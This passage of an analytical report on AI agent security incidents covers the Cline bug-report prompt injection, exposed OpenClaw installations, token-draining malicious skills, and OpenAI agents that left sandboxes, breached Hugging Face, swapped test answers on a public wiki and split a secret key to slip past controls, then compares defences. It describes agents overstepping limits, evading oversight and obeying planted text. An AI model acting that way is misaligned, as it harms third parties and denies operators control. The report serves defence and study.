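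Bargury claims high confidence in the full sequence. That is justified for the attempt on 28 January but less so for the theft, because he couldn't recover some of the files the attacker had used. A log of Claude's commands from that night would probably show whether he is right about the theft. The attacker could have obtained the credential another way, but that wouldn't explain the failures in the job that held it.

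He also thinks the attacker was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, because the payload was harmless and the same account had probed a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic a day earlier. This is plausible, although a demonstration didn't require installing software on strangers' machines.

### Why planted instructions keep working

Cline's job inserted the title of a bug report into the same prompt as the developers' instructions. *SkillBloat* (Zheng and Chen, 2026), a study of malicious add-ons, attributes prompt injection to this mixing of trusted instructions and untrusted content.

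Databases once had a similar weakness, because programs built commands by pasting in whatever a user had typed. Programmers can now send the command and the user's data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A harness can label text as coming from a web page or a bug report, and developers can train a model to give such text less authority. But the model still reads the label and the text together, and training makes it tend to respect the difference without guaranteeing that it will.

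A complete separation would also make many agents less useful. A good bug report lists the version to install and the steps to repeat, and an agent that ignored these instructions couldn't reproduce the bug. The agent has to judge which requests serve its owner's purpose, and an attacker can disguise a harmful request as a routine one.

Attackers can also keep trying. If a model resisted 99 per cent of planted instructions and each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts on a public repository cost almost nothing. The account in the Cline case opened and closed several more test reports between 28 and 31 January.

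Once a model follows the planted text, the attacker can use the agent's own permissions. Cline's agent could run commands on a machine that could write to the shared cache, so the attacker needed neither a password for the machine nor access to the release job. Rizwan concludes that giving such an agent a shell amounts to giving one to every GitHub user.

For every report, the job started a Claude session with access to web search, at Cline's expense. A stranger might therefore have got unrelated work done for free by asking for it in a report's title. There is no sign that anyone tried this.

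### OpenClaw on the open internet

OpenClaw offers an attacker much more than a bug-sorting job does. It runs continuously on its owner's machine, executes commands there, and can use messaging apps and other online services. Its control page stores keys for several AI services, according to Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026). Someone who takes over an installation may therefore gain a computer, a set of accounts and paid access to AI models.

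By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Its documentation advises owners who want remote access to use an encrypted connection, but many have put the control page directly on the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) describes a count of these pages based on their title. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, also scanned the internet for exposed control pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the first total from those scans, and longform.social compares a later total with a second count by Censys.

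| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Exposed installations | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Search for the title of the control page |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214, at 28,663 internet addresses | Internet scans for control panels |
| February, updated total | SecurityScorecard | More than 135,000 | Continued scanning |
| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 | Recognising the software by its responses and certificates |

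The date in the second row is the report's date, as given in SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026). The two companies used different methods, so the rows don't form a trend. The lower figure for March could mean that owners had closed their installations or that Censys counted more strictly.

The share of vulnerable installations is even less clear. According to Techzine, SecurityScorecard found that 12,812 installations, 32 per cent of the first total, would let an outsider run commands on the host machine. Infosecurity Magazine puts the vulnerable share at 63 per cent. HEAL Security reports that 78 per cent still ran versions from before an important security update. All three figures come from SecurityScorecard's data but seem to measure different things.

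None of these counts measures how many installations were hijacked. SecurityScorecard linked 549 installations, or 1.4 per cent of the first total, to earlier breaches. Infosecurity Magazine takes this as evidence that attackers were already getting into systems through OpenClaw. But the link may mean only that the same address was involved in an earlier breach, perhaps through other software.

### A link that gave away control

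The security update fixed CVE-2026-25253, a flaw with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. In versions before 2026.1.29, OpenClaw took a server's address from a link, connected to that server without asking and sent it the owner's access token (GCVE, *CVE-2026-25253*, 2026). An owner who clicked a malicious link could therefore give an attacker control of the assistant.

This is an ordinary software flaw that an attacker can exploit without misleading the model. The agent's permissions still matter just as much, because whoever has the token can use them.

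On 3 February, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted that demonstration code existed and that attackers couldn't easily automate the attack. Each victim has to click a link, so the flaw is better suited to targeting specific people than to mass hijacking. Open model servers are easier to exploit in bulk, since a scanner can find and use them without the owner doing anything.

Likhith describes the flaw differently, saying it gave full control to an attacker who left out a piece of information when connecting. The public record is more reliable, and Techzine's account matches it. The flaw probably posed no danger to people who got OpenClaw through Cline, because the added instruction fetched the latest version on 17 February and the fix had come out on 29 January.

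### Add-ons with hidden work

Users can extend OpenClaw and many coding agents with "skills", which are folders of written instructions, often with small programs attached. *OpenClaw's Security Crisis* (2026), an unsigned web page from ClawSpiral, counted 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. Users can install a stranger's skill with one command.

An attacker can manipulate an agent more easily through a malicious skill than through a malicious bug report, because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. Zheng and Chen cite experiments in which other researchers hid harmful code in a skill's attached programs or documentation examples. Those attacks were meant to steal data or open a backdoor into the machine. Another group of experiments, published in 2026, tested attacks meant only to increase the victim's bill.

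*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) presents an early design. The researchers took a server that gives agents access to tools and changed only the text it returned, not the tools' names or functions. The new text made the agent go through a longer series of wordy tool calls before it solved the task. A user who looked only at the answer would see nothing wrong.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, applied the idea to a complete OpenClaw installation. In their skill, they claimed that a data provider required several rounds of verification before releasing a result. In each round, the agent had to submit a long sequence of numbers, and an attached program rejected faulty sequences and made the agent repeat the round. The agent received the real result after the last round. Many genuine services have multi-step checks, so the agent had little reason to suspect this one.

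The researchers tested three models with three versions of the skill. The table compares a normal request with the most demanding version, using median values:

| Model | Input tokens, normal request | Input tokens, malicious skill | Factor | Cost per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 | $0.02 → $0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 | $0.19 → $1.01 |
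| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 | $0.008 → $0.023 |

Claude didn't return the expected result in this version, so its owner would have paid five times as much for nothing. It succeeded with the two milder versions, using about four times the normal input. DeepSeek wrote a short program to produce the number sequences, so longer sequences hardly raised its consumption, but it still had to go through all the rounds.

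Dong and colleagues found that, at the list prices they used, the models' output made up only 4 to 8 per cent of the cost in the most demanding version. The rest was input, because a harness resends the whole growing record to the model at every step. An attacker can therefore raise the bill by adding steps, even if the agent writes little in each. *Beyond Max Tokens*, by contrast, treats the text a model writes as the main driver of cost.

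The dollar figures are upper limits because Dong and colleagues didn't subtract the discount that providers often give for text a model has already processed. In the most demanding version, such text made up more than 90 per cent of each model's input. They also compared the skill with a similar normal request, so the factors are rough measures of the extra cost.

### What optimised skills can do

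Zheng and Chen took 50 real skills, with one task each, and used GPT-5.5 to search for the most expensive version of each skill. The model rewrote every skill in 15 ways, for example by adding repeated quality checks or demanding longer reports. They ran the target agent with each version, picked the most expensive and refined it in five more rounds.

| Agent and model | Average factor | Median | Highest | Tasks completed, original → malicious |
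| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with GLM-4.7-Flash | 9.3 | 4.9 | 71.6 | 76% → 80% |
| Claude Code with GLM-5 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 21.5 | 90% → 92% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.1 | 6.1 | 75.9 | 86% → 92% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 26.4 | 94% → 88% |

The completion rates show why a victim might not notice, though another language model judged whether each task was complete. In both pairs, the more capable model wasted less, but two pairs are too few to show that this holds generally.

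The factors compare the most expensive of about 20 runs with the average of three baseline runs. Agents vary a good deal from run to run, so some of the increase could be luck. Zheng and Chen partly addressed this by testing ten of the finished skills on three new inputs each. The skills kept 92 per cent of their original factor on average, whereas an increase caused only by luck would have mostly disappeared. They ran this test only with GLM-5.

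### One bill, step by step

In one of the tasks, a user asked Codex with GPT-5.5 to sort the entries in a meditation log under four headings. With the original skill, the agent used 38,410 tokens. The malicious version raised this by a factor of 26.39:

38,410 × 26.39 ≈ 1.01 million tokens

The list price Zheng and Chen used in August 2026 was $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Their totals imply about 1 million input tokens and 13,700 output tokens:

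(1.00 × $5) + (0.0137 × $30) ≈ $5.41

The original task cost $0.21. Someone who ran it 20 times a day would pay about $108 instead of $4. The extra money paid for work the agent actually did. It ran 28 commands instead of 3 and made 10 file edits instead of none.

This was the worst of the 50 tasks for GPT-5.5. At the median factor of 4.36, the same request would cost about $0.92. Costs also seem to grow by a smaller factor for expensive tasks than for cheap ones, since the total for the whole set rose by a factor of only 3.5, from $133.34 to $464.31. For a company estimating its possible losses, 3.5 is a better guide than the average of 6 or the maximum of 26.

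### Gaining a resource and wasting one

The attacker gets none of those five dollars, which go to the AI provider for tokens used on pointless checks. The attack suits someone who wants to harm a competitor or exhaust a victim's quota so that other work stops. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue accordingly lists it separately from resource hijacking. Zheng and Chen ran their tests on their own machines, and Dong and colleagues used their own installations and accounts, so neither study shows that anyone has used such skills against real victims.

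An intruder who controls an OpenClaw installation can benefit by using the stored keys to query AI models, selling the access or running a miner on the owner's machine. The owner can then lose as much as the account allows. A wasteful skill costs its victim money only when the agent uses it, apart from the small cost of including its text in every prompt. But the same skill can affect everyone who installs it, and OpenClaw can run skills on a schedule without the owner present. Dong and colleagues turned off scheduled runs to protect their budget.

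Waste may be harder to notice than theft, because a wasteful skill spends money on the owner's own tasks and usually delivers the right answer, while a thief's queries are unrelated to anything the owner asked for. In the runs Dong and colleagues examined for visible signs, the skill added 24 to 56 seconds. A chat window might show the repeated tool calls, but a terminal can replace them with brief progress messages, and a scheduled run may show the owner nothing until the bill arrives.

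## The weaknesses the cases share, and how the cases differ

Cline's developers, OpenAI's test engineers and the RSIGym researchers built quite different systems with similar weaknesses. Seven kinds of weakness account for most of what went wrong in the cases so far. Almost every case involves a credential that somebody had shared too widely or left where an agent or attacker could find it.

### Seven kinds of weakness

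- An indirect way out through a trusted service: an agent can't reach something directly, but it can reach a shared service that can. OpenAI's package server led to the internet in this way, and Cline's cache led from the bug-report job to the release job.
- Credentials shared too widely or left within reach: a key allows more than its holder needs, or somebody stores it where an agent or a stranger can read it.
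- A limit enforced on one route only: a budget or a list of permitted models covers some ways of using a resource but not others, as in the RSIGym experiment by Meng and colleagues.
- Services open without a password: anyone who finds the address can use the service, as with many of the model servers that criminals look for.
- Untrusted text taken as instruction: the agent follows words from someone with no authority over it, such as the title of a bug report.
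- Tasks with no legitimate solution: the permitted route is missing or blocked, and the agent looks for another.
- Alerts that nobody connects to an agent: a security system notices the activity, but the people who see the alert blame something else, as ROME's developers did at first.

An indirect way out through a permitted service is easy to overlook because the agent needs that service for its work. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) notes that a list of permitted destinations would not have caught the messages OpenAI's agents left on the package server, because the server was on the list.

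Exposed credentials can cost ordinary users money. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which relays an article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust, describes a leak at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent. In October 2026, OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other providers had leaked. It said 1.4 per cent of users were affected. Some reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. OpenCode could not cancel the keys, because only the company that issued a key can do that.

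A service may also be open on purpose. DSEwiki, a German wiki for programmers, lets anyone edit it. In May, OpenAI agents turned it into a message board, where they swapped answers to test questions and ways around their restrictions. Khaleej Times' *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026) reports about 18,000 messages, while NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Agents Hijacked A German Website Months Before Hugging Face Breach* reports nearly 15,000 edits. Both figures could be right, since one edit can contain several messages.

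### Which cases had which weakness

In this table, a dash means that the published accounts don't report the weakness. It may still have been there.

| Case | Indirect way out | Credentials | One-route limit | Open service | Untrusted text | No legitimate solution | Unconnected alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME's reported mining | – | – | – | – | Possible | – | Yes |
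| RSIGym budget bypass | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Anthropic's three breaches | – | Yes | – | – | – | Partly | Partly |
| AISI's tests | – | Yes | – | – | Partly | Partly | – |
| Self-copying experiments | – | Planted | – | Planted | – | – | – |
| Criminal agent in Symantec's honeypot | – | Sought | – | Sought | – | – | – |
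| Cline | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| OpenClaw and its add-ons | – | Yes | – | Partly | In tests | – | – |

Some of the partial entries are debatable. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the agents but let the run continue, so they misjudged the danger more than the source. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings the company missed or didn't act on. Hugging Face recognised that an agent had attacked it but didn't know whose. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward. In Anthropic's case, PyPI removed the malicious package, but Anthropic learned of its model's part only from its own review.

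Credentials appear in eight of the nine rows. The exception is ROME, and Alibaba has published too little about that case to rule them out. The pattern is not very surprising, because computers grant most access through credentials, and an agent that goes far enough beyond its task will usually need one.

But a credential was rarely the only problem. Datadog Security Labs' *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* describes an attack much like the one on Cline. Text in a bug report could lead a coding agent to a cloud credential and then to the project behind it. Every part of that chain worked as its owners had configured it, so someone who checked each part separately might have found nothing wrong.

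The last three rows, where outsiders exploit or send an agent, mainly involve weaknesses an attacker can find from outside, such as open services, leaked keys and agents that read public text. Blocked tasks and misread alerts appear only where agents went beyond their instructions. A scan for ordinary vulnerabilities would not find these two weaknesses, because they depend on how the operator designs and monitors the work.

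OpenAI's case has entries in six of the seven columns, more than any other, partly because the attack was long and varied and partly because three organisations described it in detail. ROME's row is nearly empty, mostly because there is little evidence about the case.

### Old weaknesses and new ones

Intruders used leaked passwords and unprotected services long before language models existed. Guan and colleagues built such flaws into the machines their worm attacked. One target ran a data-analysis program that required no login, and another accepted a password that also worked elsewhere.

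According to Token Security, agents change security through the volume of their actions as much as through their ingenuity. On the busiest day in Hugging Face's record, the agents took 7,677 actions, about one every 11 seconds. An ordinary scanning script is much faster but less able to change its approach after a failure.

Enforcing a limit on only one route is also an old weakness, but it matters more with agents. A conventional program uses the route its programmer wrote, so a gap elsewhere may never do harm. An agent chooses its own route and may find a gap its operator didn't know about. Shared credentials and indirect ways out are also old weaknesses that matter more with agents for the same reason.

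Two of the weaknesses exist only because a model makes the decisions. One is that an agent can treat untrusted text as instructions. In a newsletter on Microsoft's classification of agent failures, mrdecentralize points out that an attacker can now change an agent's behavior by putting a sentence in a tool's description, where there is no malicious code for a scanner to find. This is new for software, though fraudsters have long used the same trick on employees.

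The other is a task with no legitimate solution. A conventional program that can't open a file reports an error and stops, but an agent may look for another way to get the file. Guan and colleagues observed a mild form of this initiative in two runs of their worm. The agent set its copy to restart automatically if somebody stopped it, once by registering it as a system service and once with a scheduled task. The instructions hadn't asked for this, and it didn't count towards success. The researchers think the agent inferred it from the general goal of keeping a copy running. Users value the same readiness to fill in missing steps when they are harmless.

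Misreading alerts is also an old problem, but agents make alerts harder to interpret. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises a workshop with more than 400 participants, who warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, machines and accounts may not capture an agent's unauthorised actions. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because an agent can behave differently the next time.

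### How OWASP's list compares

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, released a list of ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) draws on earlier incidents. Most of the cases above came later, so they are a fair test of how well the list covers new incidents.

| Weakness | Nearest OWASP entry | Fit |
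| --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect way out | Tool Misuse | Partial: covers the agent's misuse of a service, but not the route the service opens |
| Credentials | Identity & Privilege Abuse | Close |
| One-route limit | None | – |
| Open service | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Partial: covers only messages between agents |
| Untrusted text | Agent Goal Hijack, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, Memory & Context Poisoning | Close: three entries for different places where an attacker can plant text |
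| No legitimate solution | Rogue Agents | Partial: covers the behaviour but not this cause |
| Unconnected alert | None | – |

The other three OWASP entries are Unexpected Code Execution, Cascading Failures and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. They mostly describe what happens after something has gone wrong. In Cline's case, for example, planted text led to unexpected code execution.

OWASP's list covers attackers best and mistakes by the operator least well. That makes sense for a company whose agent deals with strangers, but the largest case here began with impossible tasks and a poorly isolated server. For example, Auth0 describes Insecure Inter-Agent Communication as a lack of proof that messages are genuine, which lets an attacker forge or intercept them. The problem in OpenAI's case was that the agents had a message board at all, even though most of the messages on it were genuine.

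Summaries of the list also differ on what a rogue agent is. Auth0 restricts the term to compromised agents, which would exclude OpenAI's agents because nobody had tampered with them. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* adds malicious agents and mentions self-replication. Sotiropoulos and his co-authors themselves refer to "self-directed action", which fits the July incidents much better.

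### Aims, losses and evidence

| Case | Who wanted the hijack | What the agent or attacker took or sought | Aim or means | Known harm | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | Apparently nobody | GPU time and a tunnel to the outside | Unclear | Lost training capacity | Weak: no logs, and a conflicting post |
| RSIGym | No person | Queries to about 14 models | Probably a means | $0.06 | Good, but without the agent's instructions |
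| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No person | Servers, storage and credentials | Means | Stolen private data and a costly clean-up | Strong: records from both companies and an outside review |
| Anthropic | No person | Access to three organisations | Means | Exposed credentials and live data | Fair: mostly Anthropic's own account |
| AISI | No person | Accounts, a token and briefly one isolated machine | Means | None found | Good: a detailed timeline and replays |
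| Self-copying experiments | Researchers | Test machines | Aim | None | Good for ability only |
| Symantec's honeypot | Criminals | Model queries, and machines for mining | Both | None shown | Good for the plan, none for success |
| Cline | An unknown outsider | A job's shell and a publishing credential | Means | About 4,000 downloads | Strong at both ends, inferred in between |
| OpenClaw | Various outsiders | Computers and stored keys | Varies | Unknown | Counts of exposed systems, not of hijacks |

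When no person had asked for the hijack, the agent nearly always took the resource to carry out its task. Cryptocurrency mining would be the clear exception, but it appears only in the ROME case, which has the weakest evidence.

Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who worked on the company's reconstruction, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This matches the agents' written reasoning. Fortune also suggests that OpenAI's models may not have considered the work cheating. That is harder to accept, because some agents wrote that they had no permission.

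A thief with stolen access, not an agent acting on its own initiative, ran up the largest bill in this field, nearly $1 million. No published loss from the nine cases is that large.

### Attempts to count incidents

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger contained 59 incidents on 30 October, all from July 2025 to September 2026. The companies had fully disclosed the root cause in about 14 incidents (24 per cent) and the exact model and version in about seven (12 per cent).

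The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. AISI took 10 days. Anthropic took at least three months to disclose its earliest breach, mainly because it hadn't noticed it. OpenAI disclosed 10 days after the break-in at Hugging Face, but 56 days after its agents first used other people's Hugging Face accounts on 26 May.

The true median time to disclosure is probably longer, because the ledger is dated 30 October and omits incidents that had not been disclosed by then. An incident from September could appear in it only if disclosure took less than 60 days.

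Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) is a timeline of reported incidents in which agents "escaped their sandbox, exceeded their mandate or acted without authorization". Unlike Manifold's wording, this doesn't require harm, so the timeline can include a harmless sandbox escape. It sorts events by company, model, technique and initial access. An event involving two models counts once for each, so the numbers in a chart can add up to more than the number of events. The total changes as the timeline's author, Paolo Passeri, adds cases.

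Other lists reach quite different totals:

| Source | Incidents | Period | What counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manifold Security | 59 | July 2025 to September 2026 | Harmful actions the operator did not intend |
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | 30 | Since 2022 | Incidents with autonomous agents, including deleted files and financial transactions |
| PointGuard AI | Nearly 80 | 2025 to February 2026 | AI security incidents, including demonstrated vulnerabilities |
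| Unnamed sources cited by Axios | Tens of thousands | September 2026 | Episodes under investigation, including some internal tests |

The Vienna figure comes from ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, and Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* repeats the Axios figure. PointGuard AI (2026) states that more than half of its incidents happened in the first 90 days of 2026. It published this announcement on 18 February, the 49th day of the year, so the claim can't be right as written.

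Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* records actual harm separately from researchers' demonstrations, and argues that totals mixing the two are meaningless. That is a little strong, because defenders can still learn from a demonstrated flaw. But PointGuard's total clearly can't measure how many people came to harm.

Which cases count as incidents depends on the wording of the definition. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes guidance that NIST and two other US agencies published on 16 October. The guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction from anyone and that undermines its operator's controls. Prompt injection counts as instruction, so Cline's case falls outside the definition but could be in Manifold's ledger. ROME's mining qualifies only if no planted text caused it. The sponsored article that Lebanon24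 relays raises the objection that investigators seldom know an agent's intention at the start and have only its identity, permissions and record of actions. This is a good objection to using the definition during an emergency, but a weaker one to using it in statistics compiled afterwards.

These lists can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many agent runs there were. The same article cites BeyondTrust research in which coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, in response to roughly 132,000 prompts. Those commands are only a small part of what agents do worldwide.

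The rates in the two cases with a known total of runs also can't be compared directly, because Anthropic and AISI counted different actions under different conditions. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, while AISI found actions that went beyond the test in 10 of 122, a rate almost 2,000 times as high. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly warns against reading AISI's figure as a failure rate for commercial products.

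Disclosure is also largely voluntary. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) complained in March that AI developers, unlike operators of critical infrastructure, have no duty to report such incidents or admit outside investigators. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal by more than 120 organisations that would require participating companies to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records. Until a scheme like this exists, a company that searches its logs and publishes the results will look worse than one that never checks. Manifold has a commercial interest in making incidents visible, but its main finding, that companies leave out important details, is consistent with the gaps in ROME's case.

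### Flawed tests or a tendency of trained agents

Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* argues that treating the three cases as one problem will lead to the wrong remedies. OpenAI's sandbox failed, Anthropic's tests had a connection they should not have had, and AISI deliberately left internet access on. All three cases involved reduced safeguards, and none occurred in ordinary commercial use. Khaleej Times quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who similarly sees an avoidable failure of security and governance.

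Companies sometimes explain incidents in ordinary operation the same way. Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue* lists a 13-hour interruption to one of Amazon's cloud services, which Amazon attributed to a failure of access control rather than AI autonomy. But a failure of access control explains why an agent could do something, not why it did it. A company can have both a faulty test environment and an agent inclined to exploit it.

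The three test set-ups failed in different ways, but the agents behaved similarly. They met an obstacle, looked for a way around it and often continued after they had reason to think they were outside their task. The agents ran on models from more than one developer, so a fault in one company's sandbox can't explain the similarity. All the models had been trained in ways that reward finishing tasks, which could explain it.

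Agents have also shown signs of this behaviour outside hacking tests. The OpenAI agents that first misused the package server in May were working on ordinary training tasks. The wiki edits are harder to interpret, because agents that swap answers to test questions were probably in training or a test. In a further case, reported by ITWeb, an agent at OpenAI was trying to get hold of work that belonged to a different team. Along the way it posted a secret access key publicly on GitHub, split into pieces so that security controls wouldn't catch it. OpenAI has also disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms.

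The Coalition for Secure AI also describes an agent that, while booking a gym class, tested whether it could interfere with other people's reservations. It tried this on the person at the top of a waiting list, and it worked. The case involved no hacking test and no sandbox to escape. The coalition calls it a failure of authority, not of containment, because the agent had legitimate access to the booking system.

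These examples make it unlikely that test environments fully explain the behavior, but they don't show that every trained agent behaves this way. In AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 often tried to attack outsiders and Opus 5.5 never did, although Opus 5.5 may have suspected it was being tested. If the difference is real, training can reduce the tendency as well as create it.

The evidence is consistent with the view that some recent models tend to exceed their permissions when a task is blocked and another route is open. Faulty test environments made the consequences much worse by letting agents reach other people's systems. How often agents do this in everyday work is unknown, because the best-documented cases come from tests that gave them hard tasks, long runs and few safeguards.

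## Protective measures and the evidence that they work

After the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened the environments in which they train and test agents, and government agencies published advice on securing them. Much of this is ordinary security practice, such as closing unneeded connections. There is little evidence so far of how well these measures work on agents, and most of it comes from cases in which a barrier held or failed, a few experiments, and the companies' own measurements.

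### Why one repair wasn't enough in July

OpenAI's repair of its package server on 5 and 6 July blocked the known route to the internet. According to OpenAI, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. But two days later, agents got through by another route and started a new message board.

The repair had fixed specific flaws, but every sandbox could still reach a server with outbound access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent created the new message folders without logging in, so removing the shared credential couldn't prevent a new board. The agents also faced the same test, including its unsolved tasks.

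From 20 July, OpenAI took much stricter measures. It blocked the hacking test from running, initially cut off all outbound access from its research sandboxes, and required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine. It eventually removed the package server from this environment. Responders also deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

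In the longer term, OpenAI plans to have several independent barriers against each danger. Independence matters at least as much as the number of barriers. If two barriers each let through 1 attempt in 100 and fail independently, 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But if both depend on the same package server, one flaw in it may defeat both.

It is unclear whether these changes have reduced the number of incidents. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian healthcare database. The case became public in September, but the article doesn't say whether the hack happened before or after the changes.

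### Seven measures and their costs

No single measure addresses all seven kinds of weakness, and each makes agents less useful or more expensive to run.

| Measure | Weaknesses it addresses | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking outbound access by default | Indirect way out | Agents can't freely download software or look things up |
| Stronger isolation between workloads | Indirect way out, open services | More machines, slower starts and fewer shared files |
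| A short-lived credential for each agent | Credentials | More administration, and renewals during long jobs |
| Spending caps on every route | One-route limit | A legitimate job may stop halfway |
| Approval for risky actions | Untrusted text, no legitimate solution | Agents have to wait for people |
| Automated review of actions | Unconnected alerts, untrusted text | Computing costs, delays and false alarms |
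| Removing unsolvable tasks from training | No legitimate solution | Work to check each task, and the loss of some hard ones |

### Outbound access and isolation

When an operator blocks outbound access by default, programs can connect only to approved destinations. OpenAI now blocks its high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through other services. Workloads that need web content can use only a cached service.

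Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar default for hacking tests. The sandbox may connect only to the model, and testers must check this before every evaluation and keep the credentials for that connection outside the sandbox. Keeping the credentials outside would have prevented the budget bypass in RSIGym, where Opus 5 found such credentials in its own container.

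Blocking works only on the routes it covers, so a list of approved destinations is only as safe as the services on it. OpenAI's package server was on such a list.

Some tests also become less realistic without internet access, which is why AISI had left it on. Anthropic allows exceptions if testers can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its permitted scope. This is hard to do, since AISI's agents had been going beyond the scope of their test for three days before anyone noticed.

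Isolation keeps a workload from reaching its host machine or other workloads. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends using infrastructure only once where possible and limiting agents' communication to the intended channels. If OpenAI had given each run its own package server, later agents would not have found notes from earlier ones. Cline's bug-report job could not have altered files for the release job if the two had used separate caches.

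Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal tests for escapes and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had exploited various mistakes in the sandboxes' configuration, but none of these led to a break-in to an outside system. This is mildly reassuring, but the search relied on automated monitors and can't show how well the sandboxes would withstand agents as persistent as OpenAI's. Two of those agents took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, so OpenAI now plans a separate layer of network controls outside that machine.

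### Credentials and spending caps

If each agent has its own credential, an operator can see which agent did what and can cut one off without stopping the rest. In their guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic key, listing the keys in a central register, and denying access to any key that isn't listed. They also warn against checking permissions only when a system starts, because an attacker could later exploit a permission that should have lapsed.

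Nobody has measured how much short-lived credentials reduce hijacking, but the known cases suggest that they would help. Somebody published the unauthorised version of Cline eight days after the flaw became public, using a credential that should no longer have worked. The 14 Hugging Face tokens that an agent found in a public dataset would probably have been useless if they had expired soon after being issued. Short-lived credentials don't help when an agent misuses access it is supposed to have, as ROME may have done with its GPUs.

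Some experimental evidence suggests that narrower credentials work. In ScienceIDE, an agent's score fell after the provider restricted the agent's key to approved models. A drop would be expected if the agent had lost a forbidden source of help, but scores also vary between runs.

Operators may have to build parts of such a system themselves. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology don't yet fully meet its principles.

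A spending cap works best when the provider that bills the account enforces it, because the provider receives every query made with that account, unlike RSIGym's budget program. Each cap limits spending at only one provider, so an agent with keys for three providers needs a cap at each one.

A thief who ran up $100,000 a day, as in some cases of LLMjacking, would reach a $500 cap in about seven minutes if the provider counted charges immediately. In the case that cost nearly $1 million in under eight hours, a provider that counted charges only once an hour could have allowed about $125,000 in charges before the cap took effect. A limit on queries per minute would reduce this risk.

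When a thief uses up a capped budget, the owner's work stops too, but most owners would still prefer an interruption to an unlimited bill. The evidence that caps hold is indirect and comes mainly from the experiment in which a limit on coding agents' processor time held almost exactly.

### Approval by people

Paul Cragg, NormCyber's chief technology officer, tells ITPro that a person should approve anything irreversible, such as deletions, payments, access changes and messages to outsiders. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, it could classify its own risky action as harmless.

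People have stopped at least one attack, when a maintainer rejected the malicious code from AISI's agent. But people also let dangerous things through, as OpenAI's on-call staff did after the alert of 27 June. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer.

The number of requests makes careful review difficult. If 1 per cent of the 1.28 million commands in BeyondTrust's four-week study had needed approval, people would have had to make 640 decisions per working day. Requiring approval is therefore practical only for a short list of actions, and an agent can do a lot of harm with actions that aren't on the list.

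### Automated review

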